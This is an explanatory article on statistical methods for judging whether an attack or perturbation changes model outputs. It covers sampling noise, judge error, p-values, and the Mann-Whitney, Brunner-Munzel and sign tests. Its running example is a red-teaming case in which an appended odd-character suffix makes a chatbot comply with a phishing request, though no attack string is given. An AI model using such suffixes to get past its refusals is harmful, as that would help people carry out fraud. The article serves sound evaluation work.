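# Statistical tests for whether an attack or perturbation changes a model's outputs

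## What it means to test whether a model's outputs changed

Researchers who study the security and reliability of AI models often change something, such as the wording of a prompt, a few pixels of an image or the model's weights, to see whether the outputs change. A deliberate change like this is called a *perturbation*, and a perturbation meant to cause harm or error is called an *attack*. Outputs also vary for reasons unrelated to the perturbation, so researchers use statistical tests to judge whether the difference they see is larger than ordinary variation would easily produce.

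Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for help with a phishing email, and the chatbot refuses, as it should. She adds a string of odd characters to the end of the request, sends it again, and the chatbot complies. This one pair of answers doesn't prove that the suffix caused the change, because the chatbot might sometimes comply without it. If it complies with the plain request one time in five, sending that request twice would produce a refusal followed by compliance 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that each answer is one draw from a distribution of possible answers, so two answers can differ by chance.

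### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one according to those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the choice is random when a setting called temperature is above zero, and that at zero the model should, in theory, always produce the most likely token.

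Even at temperature zero, a model sometimes gives different outputs for the same input. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites reports that limits in the hardware's arithmetic slightly shift intermediate values, and that these shifts can grow until the model produces a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined token probabilities across several graphics processors, batch sizes and run conditions. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied appreciably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this noise, but a tester can't assume that it removes all of it.

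She also has to turn outputs into data. An image classifier's output is already a number, such as a probability of 0.93 for "stop sign". For free text, she needs a *judge*, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model. The judge might score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, or decide whether the attack succeeded. The share of attempts that the judge counts as successful is the *attack success rate* (ASR).

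A language model used as a judge adds its own noise. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) give a hypothetical case with ten answers, seven plainly harmful and three borderline, where the judge's verdict on each borderline answer is a coin flip. The attack success rate can then range from 70% to 100% even though the answers don't change. In their experiments, setting the judge's temperature to zero made its verdicts repeatable.

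A judge's verdicts can be repeatable and still be wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the time on each. The judge more often marks successes as failures on one system and failures as successes on the other, so the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. Collecting more answers would not correct this error.

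Then there is the choice of prompts. Some requests get past a chatbot easily and others almost never do, so a tester who happened to pick a different hundred would get a different average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this from the randomness of answering. Write the score on prompt $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the average score that the model would get on that prompt over endless reruns and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one particular run, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The variance of the average score over $n$ independently drawn prompts is then

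$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ comes from the choice of prompts and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ from the sampling of answers. In Miller's worked example, scores are yes/no and success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This makes the terms 1/12 and 1/6, so answer sampling accounts for two thirds of the variance. Asking each prompt $K$ times and averaging the scores divides that part by $K$. Two answers per prompt cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, so any larger reduction requires more prompts.

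Miller advises against lowering the temperature to eliminate $\sigma_i^2$. In a true/false version of his example, going from temperature 1 to temperature 0 removes the answer noise but triples the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4, because the model now always answers yes or always answers no to a given prompt. It also means studying the model at a temperature its users may not be using.

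Temperature can change a model's outputs without changing the average success rate much, so whether a tester detects the change can depend on which feature of the outputs they compare. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled answers from Llama 2 chat models to 100 harmful prompts under 49 decoding configurations. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. As temperature rose, though, many individual prompts' success rates fell, while fewer prompts had rates near zero.

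A deterministic classifier is a much simpler case. A fixed image classifier returns the same probabilities, apart from rounding, every time it is given the same image, so $\sigma_i^2$ is zero and only the choice of images varies. One pair of outputs is therefore enough to show whether a given perturbation changed the result *for that image*, and the tester needs statistics only to generalize to images she didn't try. A language model comes close to this case when the tester reads the probability of a one-token answer directly instead of sampling the answer, which Miller recommends where the task allows.

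### The vocabulary, on one example

In the chatbot example, the tester now collects ten answers to the plain request and ten to the request with the suffix. The judge marks two of the first ten and eight of the second ten as harmful.

The *null hypothesis* is the claim under test, here that the suffix leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. If it holds, and the twenty answers are independent, then every way of assigning the labels "plain" and "suffix" to those answers, ten of each, was equally likely. In 4,252 of the 184,756 possible assignments, the two groups differ by six or more harmful answers in either direction. The *p-value* is the ratio of these two counts, about 0.023. This fits the informal definition in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, which Wasserstein and Lazar published in 2016 for the American Statistical Association: the probability, under a specified statistical model,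 that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value.

The *significance level* is a threshold for the p-value, often 0.05. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below this threshold, as it is here at 0.023. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that researchers should set the threshold when they design the study, before they see any data.

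If the suffix does nothing and she rejects the null hypothesis anyway, she has a *false positive*. The significance level caps the long-run rate of false positives among tests of perturbations that do nothing. It doesn't give the probability that any particular result is wrong.

*Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when there is a real change of a given size. Suppose the suffix raises the true rate of harmful answers from 20% to 50%. The test above would detect this increase only about 13% of the time with ten answers per condition, but about 99% of the time with a hundred.

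The *effect size* is how large the change is. The tester estimates it at 60 percentage points (from 20% to 80%), but the estimate is rough because there are so few answers.

The p-value of 0.023 is calculated by assuming that the suffix is useless, so it can't be read as a 2.3% chance that the suffix is useless or a 97.7% chance that the attack works. Those probabilities also depend on how often suffixes work in the first place. If a tester tries 1,000 suffixes, of which 50 really work, using a test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, she can expect 40 real discoveries and about 48 false ones. More than half of the suffixes that pass her test would do nothing. Training does not reliably prevent this misreading. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000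 participants and found widespread misunderstandings in every group, including researchers and statistics teachers.

The p-value also does not measure the size of the effect. If the tester collected 10,000 answers per condition and the harmful share rose from 20% to 22%, the p-value would be about 0.0005, far smaller than 0.023, even though the change is one thirtieth as large. Wasserstein and Lazar note that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value with enough data, and that a large effect may produce an unimpressive p-value when there is little data.

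There is a further catch, and I think testers of commercial models have particular reason to mind it.

Greenland and colleagues note that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, including but not limited to the null hypothesis. If the provider updated the chatbot between the plain batch and the suffix batch, the p-value could be tiny even if the suffix had no effect.

### Three designs and what each can support

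The ten-and-ten experiment takes *many samples from one prompt*. Its result generalises only to further answers from the same model, at the same settings, to the same prompt. Collecting more answers does not support a claim about other prompts. Rauba and colleagues build their method on this design, which suits an auditor who cares about one particular input.

She needs many requests to support a claim about requests in general. She could draw 200 at random from a large pool, send 100 plain and send the other 100 with the suffix. This design uses *different prompts in the two conditions* and yields two independent samples. The result generalises to the pool, but differences between prompts add noise to the comparison, because one group of 100 may by chance contain more easy requests.

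Sending *the same prompts in both conditions* removes much of that noise. The tester sends each of 100 requests to the chatbot twice, once plain and once with the suffix, and compares the two scores for each request. Her results generalise to the same pool as before, but with more precision. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions also applies to one model under two conditions. Pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by twice the covariance of the scores, divided by the number of prompts. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, have no answer noise and correlate at 0.5, pairing halves that variance, from 1/6 to 1/12 before dividing by the number of prompts. (Miller's paper prints a reduction of one third for this example, which does not follow from his formula.) Paired data need their own tests, and so do mixed designs with several answers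 to each of many prompts, because 1,000 answers to 100 prompts are not 1,000 independent observations.

All of this assumes that the prompts represent some population, which the tester has to specify. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of the wider accuracy are more uncertain because they include error from the selection of questions, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the wider universe. Likewise, an attack's effect may be significant for the 100 prompts tested but not for harmful prompts in general.

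Few prompt sets are random samples from a larger population. Miller calls his population of questions hypothetical. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected ten published prompts that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. A test on those ten could show that a suffix changes the answers to prompts of that kind, but it would be poor evidence about dangerous requests.

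### Why researchers turn to non-parametric tests

The t-test, the most familiar test for two groups, compares their means and assumes that those means approximately follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Model scores are often far from normal. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and tend to cluster near those limits. Harmfulness scores may be badly skewed, with many 1s and a few 5s. A 1-to-5 harmfulness scale is also ordinal, which means that a 4 is worse than a 3, but nobody has established that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 1 to 2, so it is unclear what an average of 2.6 means. Non-parametric tests don't assume a distribution of a particular shape, and many of them, including the Mann-Whitney U test, use only the order of the scores. They usually have less power than the t-test when its assumptions hold. Miller sees less need for caution when the mean is the quantity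 of interest, because with many independent questions and finite variance, the average is approximately normally distributed however the individual scores are distributed. Greenland and colleagues note that non-parametric methods still depend on random sampling or randomisation, which a list of prompts chosen for convenience may not provide.

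## How the Mann-Whitney U test works and what it assumes

The Mann-Whitney U test compares two independent samples by counting how often a score from one exceeds a score from the other. It fits experiments in which a tester sends one random batch of prompts plain and a different batch with the perturbation, or repeatedly samples answers to a single prompt. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel’s instead of Mann-Whitney’s U test*, describes it as the default non-parametric test in psychology but argues for replacing it.

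Frank Wilcoxon published the first version of the test in 1945. He added up the ranks of one sample, but he gave only a few points of the total's null distribution (the probabilities of its possible values when the null hypothesis holds), according to Significance's *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path*. In *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*, Mann and Whitney (1947) defined an equivalent statistic, U, and worked out its mean, variance and large-sample behaviour. The test is therefore also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test or the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test.

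### Counting pairs

Suppose the tester sends five requests without a suffix and five different requests with one, and a judge scores each answer for harmfulness between 0 and 1.

- Original: 0.12, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.58
- Perturbed: 0.35, 0.47, 0.62, 0.71, 0.90

There are 25 ways to pair a perturbed output with an original one, and U is the number of pairs in which the perturbed output scores higher. The output at 0.35 beats three originals, the one at 0.47 beats four, and the other three beat all five, so U is 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 22. In symbols, with original scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and perturbed scores $y_1, \dots, y_m$,

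$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S(x_i, y_j)$$

where $S$ is 1 if $x_i < y_j$, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

Wilcoxon's route gives the same number. Rank all ten scores together from lowest to highest. The perturbed outputs take ranks 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which add up to $R_y = 37$. Then

$$U = R_y - \frac{m(m+1)}{2} = 37 - 15 = 22$$

The subtraction works because an output's rank in the combined list is the number of originals below it plus its rank within its own group, and the ranks within a group of five always add up to 15. The originals score higher in the other 3 of the 25 pairs. Some software reports 3 and some reports 22 for the same data, so you can't tell from U alone which group scored higher.

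Dividing U by the number of pairs gives 22/25 = 0.88. This estimates the *probability of superiority*, the chance that a random perturbed output scores higher than a random original one, with ties counted as half. It is also the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the score alone separates perturbed outputs from original ones. The *rank-biserial correlation* is the share of pairs in which the perturbed output scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower, here (22 − 3)/25 = 0.76. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no tendency either way, and equals Cliff's delta apart from a sign convention. Divine and colleagues (2018), in *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians*, also recommend the odds, here 22 to 3, or about 7.3.

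None of these measures shows *how much* higher the perturbed outputs score. If the top three had been 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61, U would still be 22. The 0.88 is estimated from only ten outputs, so it needs a confidence interval. Fay and Malinovsky (2018), in *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter*, constructed intervals compatible with the test, so that the reported p-value and interval don't contradict each other.

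### From U to a p-value

If the suffix does nothing, the perturbed outputs are equally likely to have any of the 252 possible sets of five ranks out of ten. One set gives U = 25, one gives 24, two give 23 and three give 22, so seven give a U at least as high as the observed 22. Another seven are equally extreme in the other direction, so the exact two-sided p-value is 14/252, or 0.056.

Because U takes only whole-number values, the p-value can take only certain values. The next one below 0.056 is 8/252, or 0.032. If the lowest perturbed output had scored 0.41 instead of 0.35, it would have exceeded one more original output, and the p-value would have dropped to 0.032, below the 0.05 threshold. With five outputs per group, a test set at the 0.05 level therefore has an actual significance level of 0.032.

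With very small samples, the test can't reach significance. The most extreme results are that every perturbed output outscores every original one, or the reverse. These are two of the possible rank arrangements, so the exact two-sided p-value can't be lower than two divided by the total number of arrangements.

| Outputs per group | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
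| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.00058 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000011 |

With three outputs per group, a two-sided Mann-Whitney U test can't give a p-value as low as 0.05, however strong the attack. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* (2024) gives the general rule that the p-value is always above 0.05 with seven or fewer observations in total. The lowest possible value in that range is 2/35, or 0.057, with four observations in one group and three in the other. A one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, can reach exactly 0.05 with three per group, but the tester must choose that direction before seeing the scores.

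For larger samples, software usually replaces the count with a normal approximation. Under the null hypothesis, the perturbed outputs' ranks are $m$ numbers drawn at random, without replacement, from 1 to $N$, where $N = n + m$. The variance of their total follows from that fact alone, and subtracting a constant to get U doesn't change it. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *U test* gives the results:

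$$\mathrm{E}(U) = \frac{nm}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(U) = \frac{nm(N+1)}{12}$$

With five scores per group, U has a mean of 12.5 and a variance of 22.9 under the null hypothesis, so its standard deviation is 4.79. The observed U of 22 is 9.5 above the mean, or 1.98 standard deviations, and the normal approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.047. A *continuity correction* moves U half a unit towards the mean to allow for its whole-number steps. This reduces the distance to 9, or 1.88 standard deviations, and raises the p-value to 0.060. A software setting can therefore decide whether the same ten scores are significant at 0.05. The exact p-value is 0.056, and at this sample size there is no good reason to report an approximation instead.

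Mann and Whitney tabulated the exact distribution for up to eight observations per group and found it almost normal at that size. The normal approximation is much less accurate in the far tails than in the middle of the distribution. If ten perturbed outputs all outscore ten originals, the exact p-value is about 0.00001, while the normal approximation gives 0.00016, about 14 times larger. *Cramér-type moderate deviation for double index permutation statistics* (2026) bounds the relative error of the approximation for this test. The bound grows with the cube of the number of standard deviations from the mean. It applies only when that number is at most the sixth root of the smaller sample size, which is about 2.2 for 100 outputs per group. A p-value like $10^{-9}$ from the normal formula is therefore best read as "very small" rather than as an exact value.

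### Ties

A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 will produce many ties. Tied outputs share the average of the ranks that they occupy, and pairs with equal scores add half to U. Ties also shrink the variance, so the formula needs a correction. If $t_k$ outputs share the $k$-th distinct score, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(U) = \frac{nm}{12}\left[(N+1) - \frac{\sum_k (t_k^3 - t_k)}{N(N-1)}\right]$$

In large samples, the variance of $U$ with ties is very nearly the variance without ties multiplied by $1 - \sum_k p_k^3$, where $p_k$ is the proportion of all outputs that have the $k$-th distinct score.

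Yes/no labels are the extreme case. In the earlier example, a chatbot gave two harmful answers out of ten without a suffix and eight out of ten with it. A harmful perturbed answer ranks above a harmless original one in 8 × 8 = 64 pairs, and 32 pairs are tied, so U is 64 + 16 = 80 out of 100. The probability of superiority is 0.80, which is one half plus half the difference in attack success rate. The exact p-value is 0.023, the same as before, because both calculations count the same arrangements. The normal approximation with the tie correction gives 0.009, which is too small. With ten harmful and ten harmless answers in all, U can only change in steps of ten, and a smooth curve fits such a coarse distribution badly.

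*Assumptions and testing* (2015) discusses a 1999 comparison in which eleven statistics packages gave differing results for the Mann-Whitney U test, mainly because they handled ties differently. In the example data, 19 of the 24 values were identical, and according to the post, a rank test isn't very attractive for such data anyway.

The Mann-Whitney U test can be used on data with ties, although some textbooks claim that it requires continuous data. Divine and colleagues trace this belief partly to the printed tables once used for the test, which covered only untied scores. An exact test can handle any pattern of ties by listing the arrangements of the actual scores. For large samples, Divine and colleagues cite a proof by the statistician Erich Lehmann that the normal approximation holds with ties, provided that no single score accounts for nearly all the outputs. The approximation may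 therefore be unreliable if a chatbot refuses 99% of requests in both conditions.

### Independence

The count of 252 arrangements assumes that the ten outputs are independent. Suppose the tester runs the model at temperature zero, sends every request twice, gets the same answer both times and enters all twenty scores. The duplicates add no information, and the probability of superiority is still 0.88, but the normal approximation now gives a p-value of 0.004 instead of 0.047. Paraphrases of one prompt, or requests built from one template, cause a milder form of this problem because their outputs tend to be similar.

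Sampling one prompt a hundred times gives independent outputs if each request starts a fresh conversation and the question concerns only that prompt. But if a judge model scores ten answers in one call, the scores may not be independent, because the score for one answer may depend on the other nine.

The two groups must also be independent of each other. They aren't if the same prompts appear in both, because an easy prompt tends to raise its score in each group. The U test doesn't account for this correlation and usually loses power as a result.

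### Scores that have an order

The test uses only the order of the scores, so it requires outputs that the judge can rank. Labels such as "refusal", "joke" and "wrong language" have no natural order, so ranking them would produce a meaningless U. The spacing between scores does not affect the result. For example, converting probabilities to log-odds leaves every rank and the p-value unchanged.

Karch illustrates why this matters for ordinal scales with a hypothetical therapy trial in which 10,000 people in each group report one of four levels of improvement, coded 1 to 4. The control group splits 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% across the levels, and the treated group 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. A t-test shows no difference (p > 0.999). If the lowest level is coded 0 instead of 1, the t-test shows a benefit from treatment (p = 0.005). The U test gives p > 0.999 under both codings. A 1-to-5 harmfulness scale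 could be recoded in the same way.

### Identical distributions under the null

The Mann-Whitney U test is non-parametric, but it still requires assumptions when the null hypothesis is that either group has an even chance of scoring higher. Researchers often mistake "non-parametric" for "assumption-free". For example, *How do my distributions differ* (2026) states this null hypothesis but incorrectly claims that the test requires no assumptions because it is distribution-free.

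The test is "distribution-free" only when both groups come from the same distribution. Every arrangement of ranks is then equally likely whatever the shape of that distribution, so the same null distribution of U applies even if the scores are skewed or bunched near 1. *The robusTest package* (2022) notes that if the two distributions differ, the statistic's distribution depends on their shapes, and the usual critical values are no longer right.

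Whether this matters depends on the claim under test. Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test*, call each combination of hypotheses and assumptions a *perspective* and show that the same p-value can belong to many perspectives, with a different meaning in each. A test is *valid* under a perspective if its false positive rate stays within the significance level, and *consistent* if its power approaches 1 as the samples grow. The table below lists six perspectives, all of which assume independent outputs. The first four follow Healy's summary of Fay and Proschan's paper in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, and the last two follow from Karch's discussion.

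| Null hypothesis | Alternative | Valid? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | Any difference | Yes | No |
| Same distribution | Probability of superiority is not 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Same distribution | One distribution is the other, shifted | Yes | Yes |
| Same distribution | Different means | Yes | No |
| Probability of superiority is 0.5, shapes may differ | It is not 0.5 | No | Yes |
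| Equal medians, shapes may differ | Unequal medians | No | No |

If the null hypothesis is that the suffix has no effect at all, the two distributions are identical under the null, so the assumption holds automatically and the false positive rate is correct. However, the test responds to changes in the probability of superiority and may miss other changes. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) illustrates this with two normal distributions that have the same mean but different variances. The estimated probability of superiority converges to 0.5 as the samples grow, even though the distributions differ.

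For a directional claim, such as "the suffix makes answers more harmful", the natural null hypothesis is that perturbed outputs don't tend to score higher or lower than unperturbed ones, though their scores may differ in other ways. The Mann-Whitney U test isn't valid for this null hypothesis without a further assumption. Schlag's *Who gives Direction to Statistical Testing* (2015) surveyed 32 economics papers and found that all of them used rank tests to claim that one method was better than another without making any such assumption.

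### When a rejection says something about medians

The most common directional claim is about medians. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* describes the U test as a test of medians, as do several textbooks that Divine and colleagues quote. Hart (2001) warned doctors in *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians* that this is not strictly true and that differences in spread can matter too.

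The Mann-Whitney U test can be read as a test of medians if the perturbation shifts the whole distribution of scores by the same amount, $\Delta$, without changing its shape. The medians then differ by exactly $\Delta$, and rejecting the null hypothesis means concluding that $\Delta$ is not zero. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, also states that the distributions must differ only in location. But as Divine and colleagues remark, $\Delta$ is then also the difference in means, in 5th percentiles and in every other measure of location, so even here the test has no special connection to the median.

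Model scores can rarely satisfy this condition. If some original answers already score 5 on a 1-to-5 scale, they can't shift upwards. Class probabilities have the same problem. The medians in the ten-output example differ by 0.31, and a score of 0.9 can't rise by that much. Divine and colleagues call a shift on such scales impossible. They add that even where a scale has room, a shift on whole-number scores would require every part of the distribution to move by at least one full point.

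When the two distributions have different shapes, the test can give a very different result from a comparison of medians. Divine and colleagues constructed two samples of 15 values with medians of 9 and 99 and a p-value of about 1. In another of their examples, sample A has a median of 99 and sample B a median of 9, yet B's value is higher in 72% of the pairs formed by taking one value from each sample, and the test finds B significantly higher (p = 0.046). In a real trial of aromatherapy for nausea after surgery, two groups had the same median change, but the p-value was below 0.001.

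A weaker assumption is that the suffix can only push the distribution of scores upwards, so that for every threshold at least as many perturbed outputs as original ones exceed it. Mann and Whitney designed their test for alternatives of this kind and proved it consistent against them. Under this assumption, a rejection supports the weaker conclusion that scores went up. The perturbed median can't be lower than the original one, but it can be the same. In another of Karch's examples, 40% of a control group show no improvement and 60% slight improvement, while 60% of the treated group show slight improvement and 40% become free of symptoms. Both medians are "slight improvement", even though the treated person does better in 64% of treated-control pairs and worse in none.

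After a rejection, it is therefore usually accurate to say that perturbed outputs tended to score higher than original ones, and to give the estimated probability that a perturbed output outscores an original one. If the question is about the median itself, a test of medians is more direct. According to Stata's *ranksum* manual page, the `ranksum` command tests whether two samples come from the same distribution, while a separate command, `median`, tests whether their medians are equal.

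Even "tended to outscore" can be circular when there are more than two groups. Suppose three suffixes each produce three equally likely scores on a nine-point scale. Suffix A gives 2, 4 or 9, suffix B gives 1, 6 or 8, and suffix C gives 3, 5 or 7. Then A outscores B, B outscores C, and C outscores A, each with probability 5/9. With enough outputs, all three pairwise tests would be significant, but no ranking of the suffixes would fit them. Divine and colleagues built a similar cycle from sample data. Such cycles are a good reason not to rank attacks by pairwise U tests.

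### A case the test handles badly

Suppose every original answer scores 3 for harmfulness, while each perturbed answer is equally likely to score 1 or 5, perhaps because the suffix makes the chatbot either refuse or comply fully. A random perturbed answer is then equally likely to score above or below a random original one, so the probability of superiority is 0.5.

The true variance of U is easy to find here. Let $K$ be the number of perturbed outputs that score 5. Each of them beats all $n$ originals, and each perturbed 1 loses to all of them, so $U = nK$. $K$ behaves like the number of heads in $m$ fair coin tosses, which has variance $m/4$. Therefore

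$$\mathrm{Var}(U) = \frac{n^2 m}{4}$$

The variance formula in *Optimal design of the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-test* (2022), which holds for any two distributions, gives the same result. When the two groups are the same size ($m = n$), that result is $n^3/4$.

The test uses a different variance, the one that would apply if all the outputs came from one common distribution. For large equal groups, $nm(N+1)/12$ is close to $n^3/6$. Half of all outputs score 3, a quarter score 1 and a quarter score 5, so the tie correction multiplies this by

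$$1 - \left(\tfrac12\right)^3 - \left(\tfrac14\right)^3 - \left(\tfrac14\right)^3 = \tfrac{27}{32}$$

which leaves $9n^3/64$. The true variance is 16/9 times as large, so U's true standard deviation is 4/3 of the one that the test assumes. The test rejects when U is more than 1.96 assumed standard deviations from its mean. That is only 1.47 true standard deviations, and a normal variable strays that far 14% of the time.

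The sample size cancels out, so the test rejects about 14% of the time whether there are a hundred outputs or a million. This is a poor result on either reading of the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that perturbed answers don't tend to score higher or lower, it is true here, and the test gives false positives nearly three times as often as the intended 5%. Half of those would suggest that the suffix makes the chatbot more dangerous, and half would suggest that it makes the chatbot safer. If the null hypothesis is instead that the suffix didn't change the answers at all, it is false, because the suffix changed every score, and the test fails to detect this 86% of the time.

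Unequal group sizes change the false positive rate and can make it much higher. With twice as many original outputs as perturbed ones, the same calculation gives a rate of about 25%. With twice as many perturbed outputs, it gives about 6.5%. In general, the rate rises when the smaller group's scores vary more. This problem can arise when a study runs a quick baseline many times and a slow attack only a few times.

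The example is extreme, but the fault doesn't depend on the coarse scale. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* analyzes the limiting case in which two normal distributions have equal means and one variance is negligible compared with the other. The estimated probability of superiority then has a variance of $1/(4m)$ with $m$ outputs per group. The U test assumes a variance of about $1/(6m)$, which gives a rejection rate of 11%. More moderate differences in shape produce smaller errors, which simulation studies have measured. *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (2026) advises against using the U test when the two shapes differ greatly, because of this faulty variance.

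### The Brunner-Munzel test

In 2000, Edgar Brunner and Ullrich Munzel published a corrected version of the test. It uses the same estimate, $\hat\theta = U/(nm)$, but its null hypothesis is only that the probability of superiority is 0.5, so the two distributions may differ in any other way. The test allows these differences because it estimates the variance of $\hat\theta$ from each sample separately instead of pooling the samples as if they came from the same distribution.

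The estimate uses two ranks for every output: its rank among all $N$ outputs and its rank within its own group. The first minus the second is the number of outputs in the *other* group that it beats. For the five perturbed outputs in the worked example these differences are 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. For the five originals they are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Let $S_x^2$ be the sample variance of the originals' differences and $S_y^2$ that of the perturbed outputs' differences. Both are 0.8 here. The test statistic is

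$$W = \frac{\hat\theta - 0.5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{S_x^2}{n m^2} + \dfrac{S_y^2}{m n^2}}}$$

which comes to 0.38/0.113, or 3.36. In the standard version the tester compares $W$ with a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom she also estimates from the data (8 in this example), and the p-value is 0.010.

That is far below the exact U test's 0.056, but it is suspect with only five outputs per group because the t-distribution is itself a large-sample approximation. For groups smaller than ten, Karch advises a permutation version, which computes $W$ for all 252 arrangements of the labels. Ten of them are at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.040. The exact U test gives a larger p-value because it treats all arrangements with U = 22 alike, while $W$ also depends on how the wins are spread over the outputs. A tester who runs both tests and reports the smaller p-value no longer has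 a 5% false positive rate, so she has to choose one test before looking at the results.

Advice on the minimum sample size varies. Karch considers the standard version reasonable from ten outputs per group. Divine and colleagues recommend at least 30, and an exact U test for smaller samples or heavy ties. The exact U test is the safer choice if the null hypothesis is that the perturbation does nothing. If the null hypothesis allows for a change in spread, the permutation version of Brunner-Munzel is better, because the exact U test lists every arrangement on the assumption that the distributions are identical. Karch recommends Brunner-Munzel as the default non-parametric test, since it loses little power even when the U test's assumptions hold. R and Python's SciPy library both include it.

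When the originals all score 3 and the perturbed outputs score 1 or 5, the new estimate of the variance of $\hat\theta$ is close to the true value, $1/(4m)$. Each original scores higher than the same number of perturbed outputs, so $S_x^2$ is zero. All the variation comes from the perturbed outputs, each of which scores higher than either all the originals or none. In large samples the test therefore rejects about 5% of the time. Divine and colleagues note that, strictly, the theory behind the test excludes a group whose scores are all identical. But if the originals scored a mixture of 2s, 3s and 4s, every comparison with a 1 or a 5 would come out the same, and the exclusion would no longer apply.

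The Brunner-Munzel test's 5% rejection rate is correct here because the probability of superiority really is 0.5, but it also means that the test almost always misses a suffix that has changed every answer's score. No other rank test of that probability can do better. Detecting such a change requires a test that compares whole distributions. Healy suggests the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. That gap is one half between a group of all 3s and an even mix of 1s and 5s, and a few dozen outputs per group would be ample to detect it.

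## Tests for the same prompts before and after a perturbation

Most attack experiments send the same prompts to the model with and without the perturbation. This violates the Mann-Whitney U test's assumption that the two groups of scores are independent. Tests for paired data instead use the change in each prompt's score.

### Why an unpaired test loses power

Let $X$ be a prompt's score without the perturbation and $Y$ its score with it. The variance of the change is

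$$\mathrm{Var}(Y - X) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

An unpaired test leaves out the covariance term. The covariance is usually positive because the same requests tend to be easy in both conditions, so the unpaired test overestimates the variance. If $X$ and $Y$ have equal variances and correlation $\rho$, the true variance is $1 - \rho$ times the unpaired estimate.

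Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5. The unpaired test rejects when the average change exceeds 1.96 assumed standard errors, which is 2.77 true ones. A suffix with no effect produces a change that large only 0.6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The stricter threshold also reduces power. If a paired test would detect a real effect 80% of the time, the unpaired test on the same data detects it only about 51% of the time. In large samples the same factor applies to the Mann-Whitney U test, with $\rho$ as the correlation between ranks. When the correlation is negative, the unpaired test rejects too often, with false positives about 11% of the time at $\rho = -0.5$.

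The correlation can be high in practice. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared language models with compressed versions of themselves in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. If accuracy is around 50% and compression changes the outcome on 10% of questions, which they consider typical, the correlation is about 0.8, and ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. Wang (2025) compared pairs of different models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's scores, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. A strong attack may lower the correlation by changing which prompts are easy, but testers can compute it from their own data.

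### The sign test and the signed-rank test

Suppose that a suffix changes the harmfulness scores of eight prompts by +0.30, +0.22, +0.17, +0.13, +0.10, +0.07, +0.05 and −0.03.

The *sign test* uses only the direction of each change. If the suffix does nothing, each change is as likely to be a rise as a fall, so the number of rises behaves like the number of heads in eight coin tosses. Of the 256 possible sequences, 18 are at least as uneven as a seven-to-one split, so the two-sided p-value is 18/256, or 0.070.

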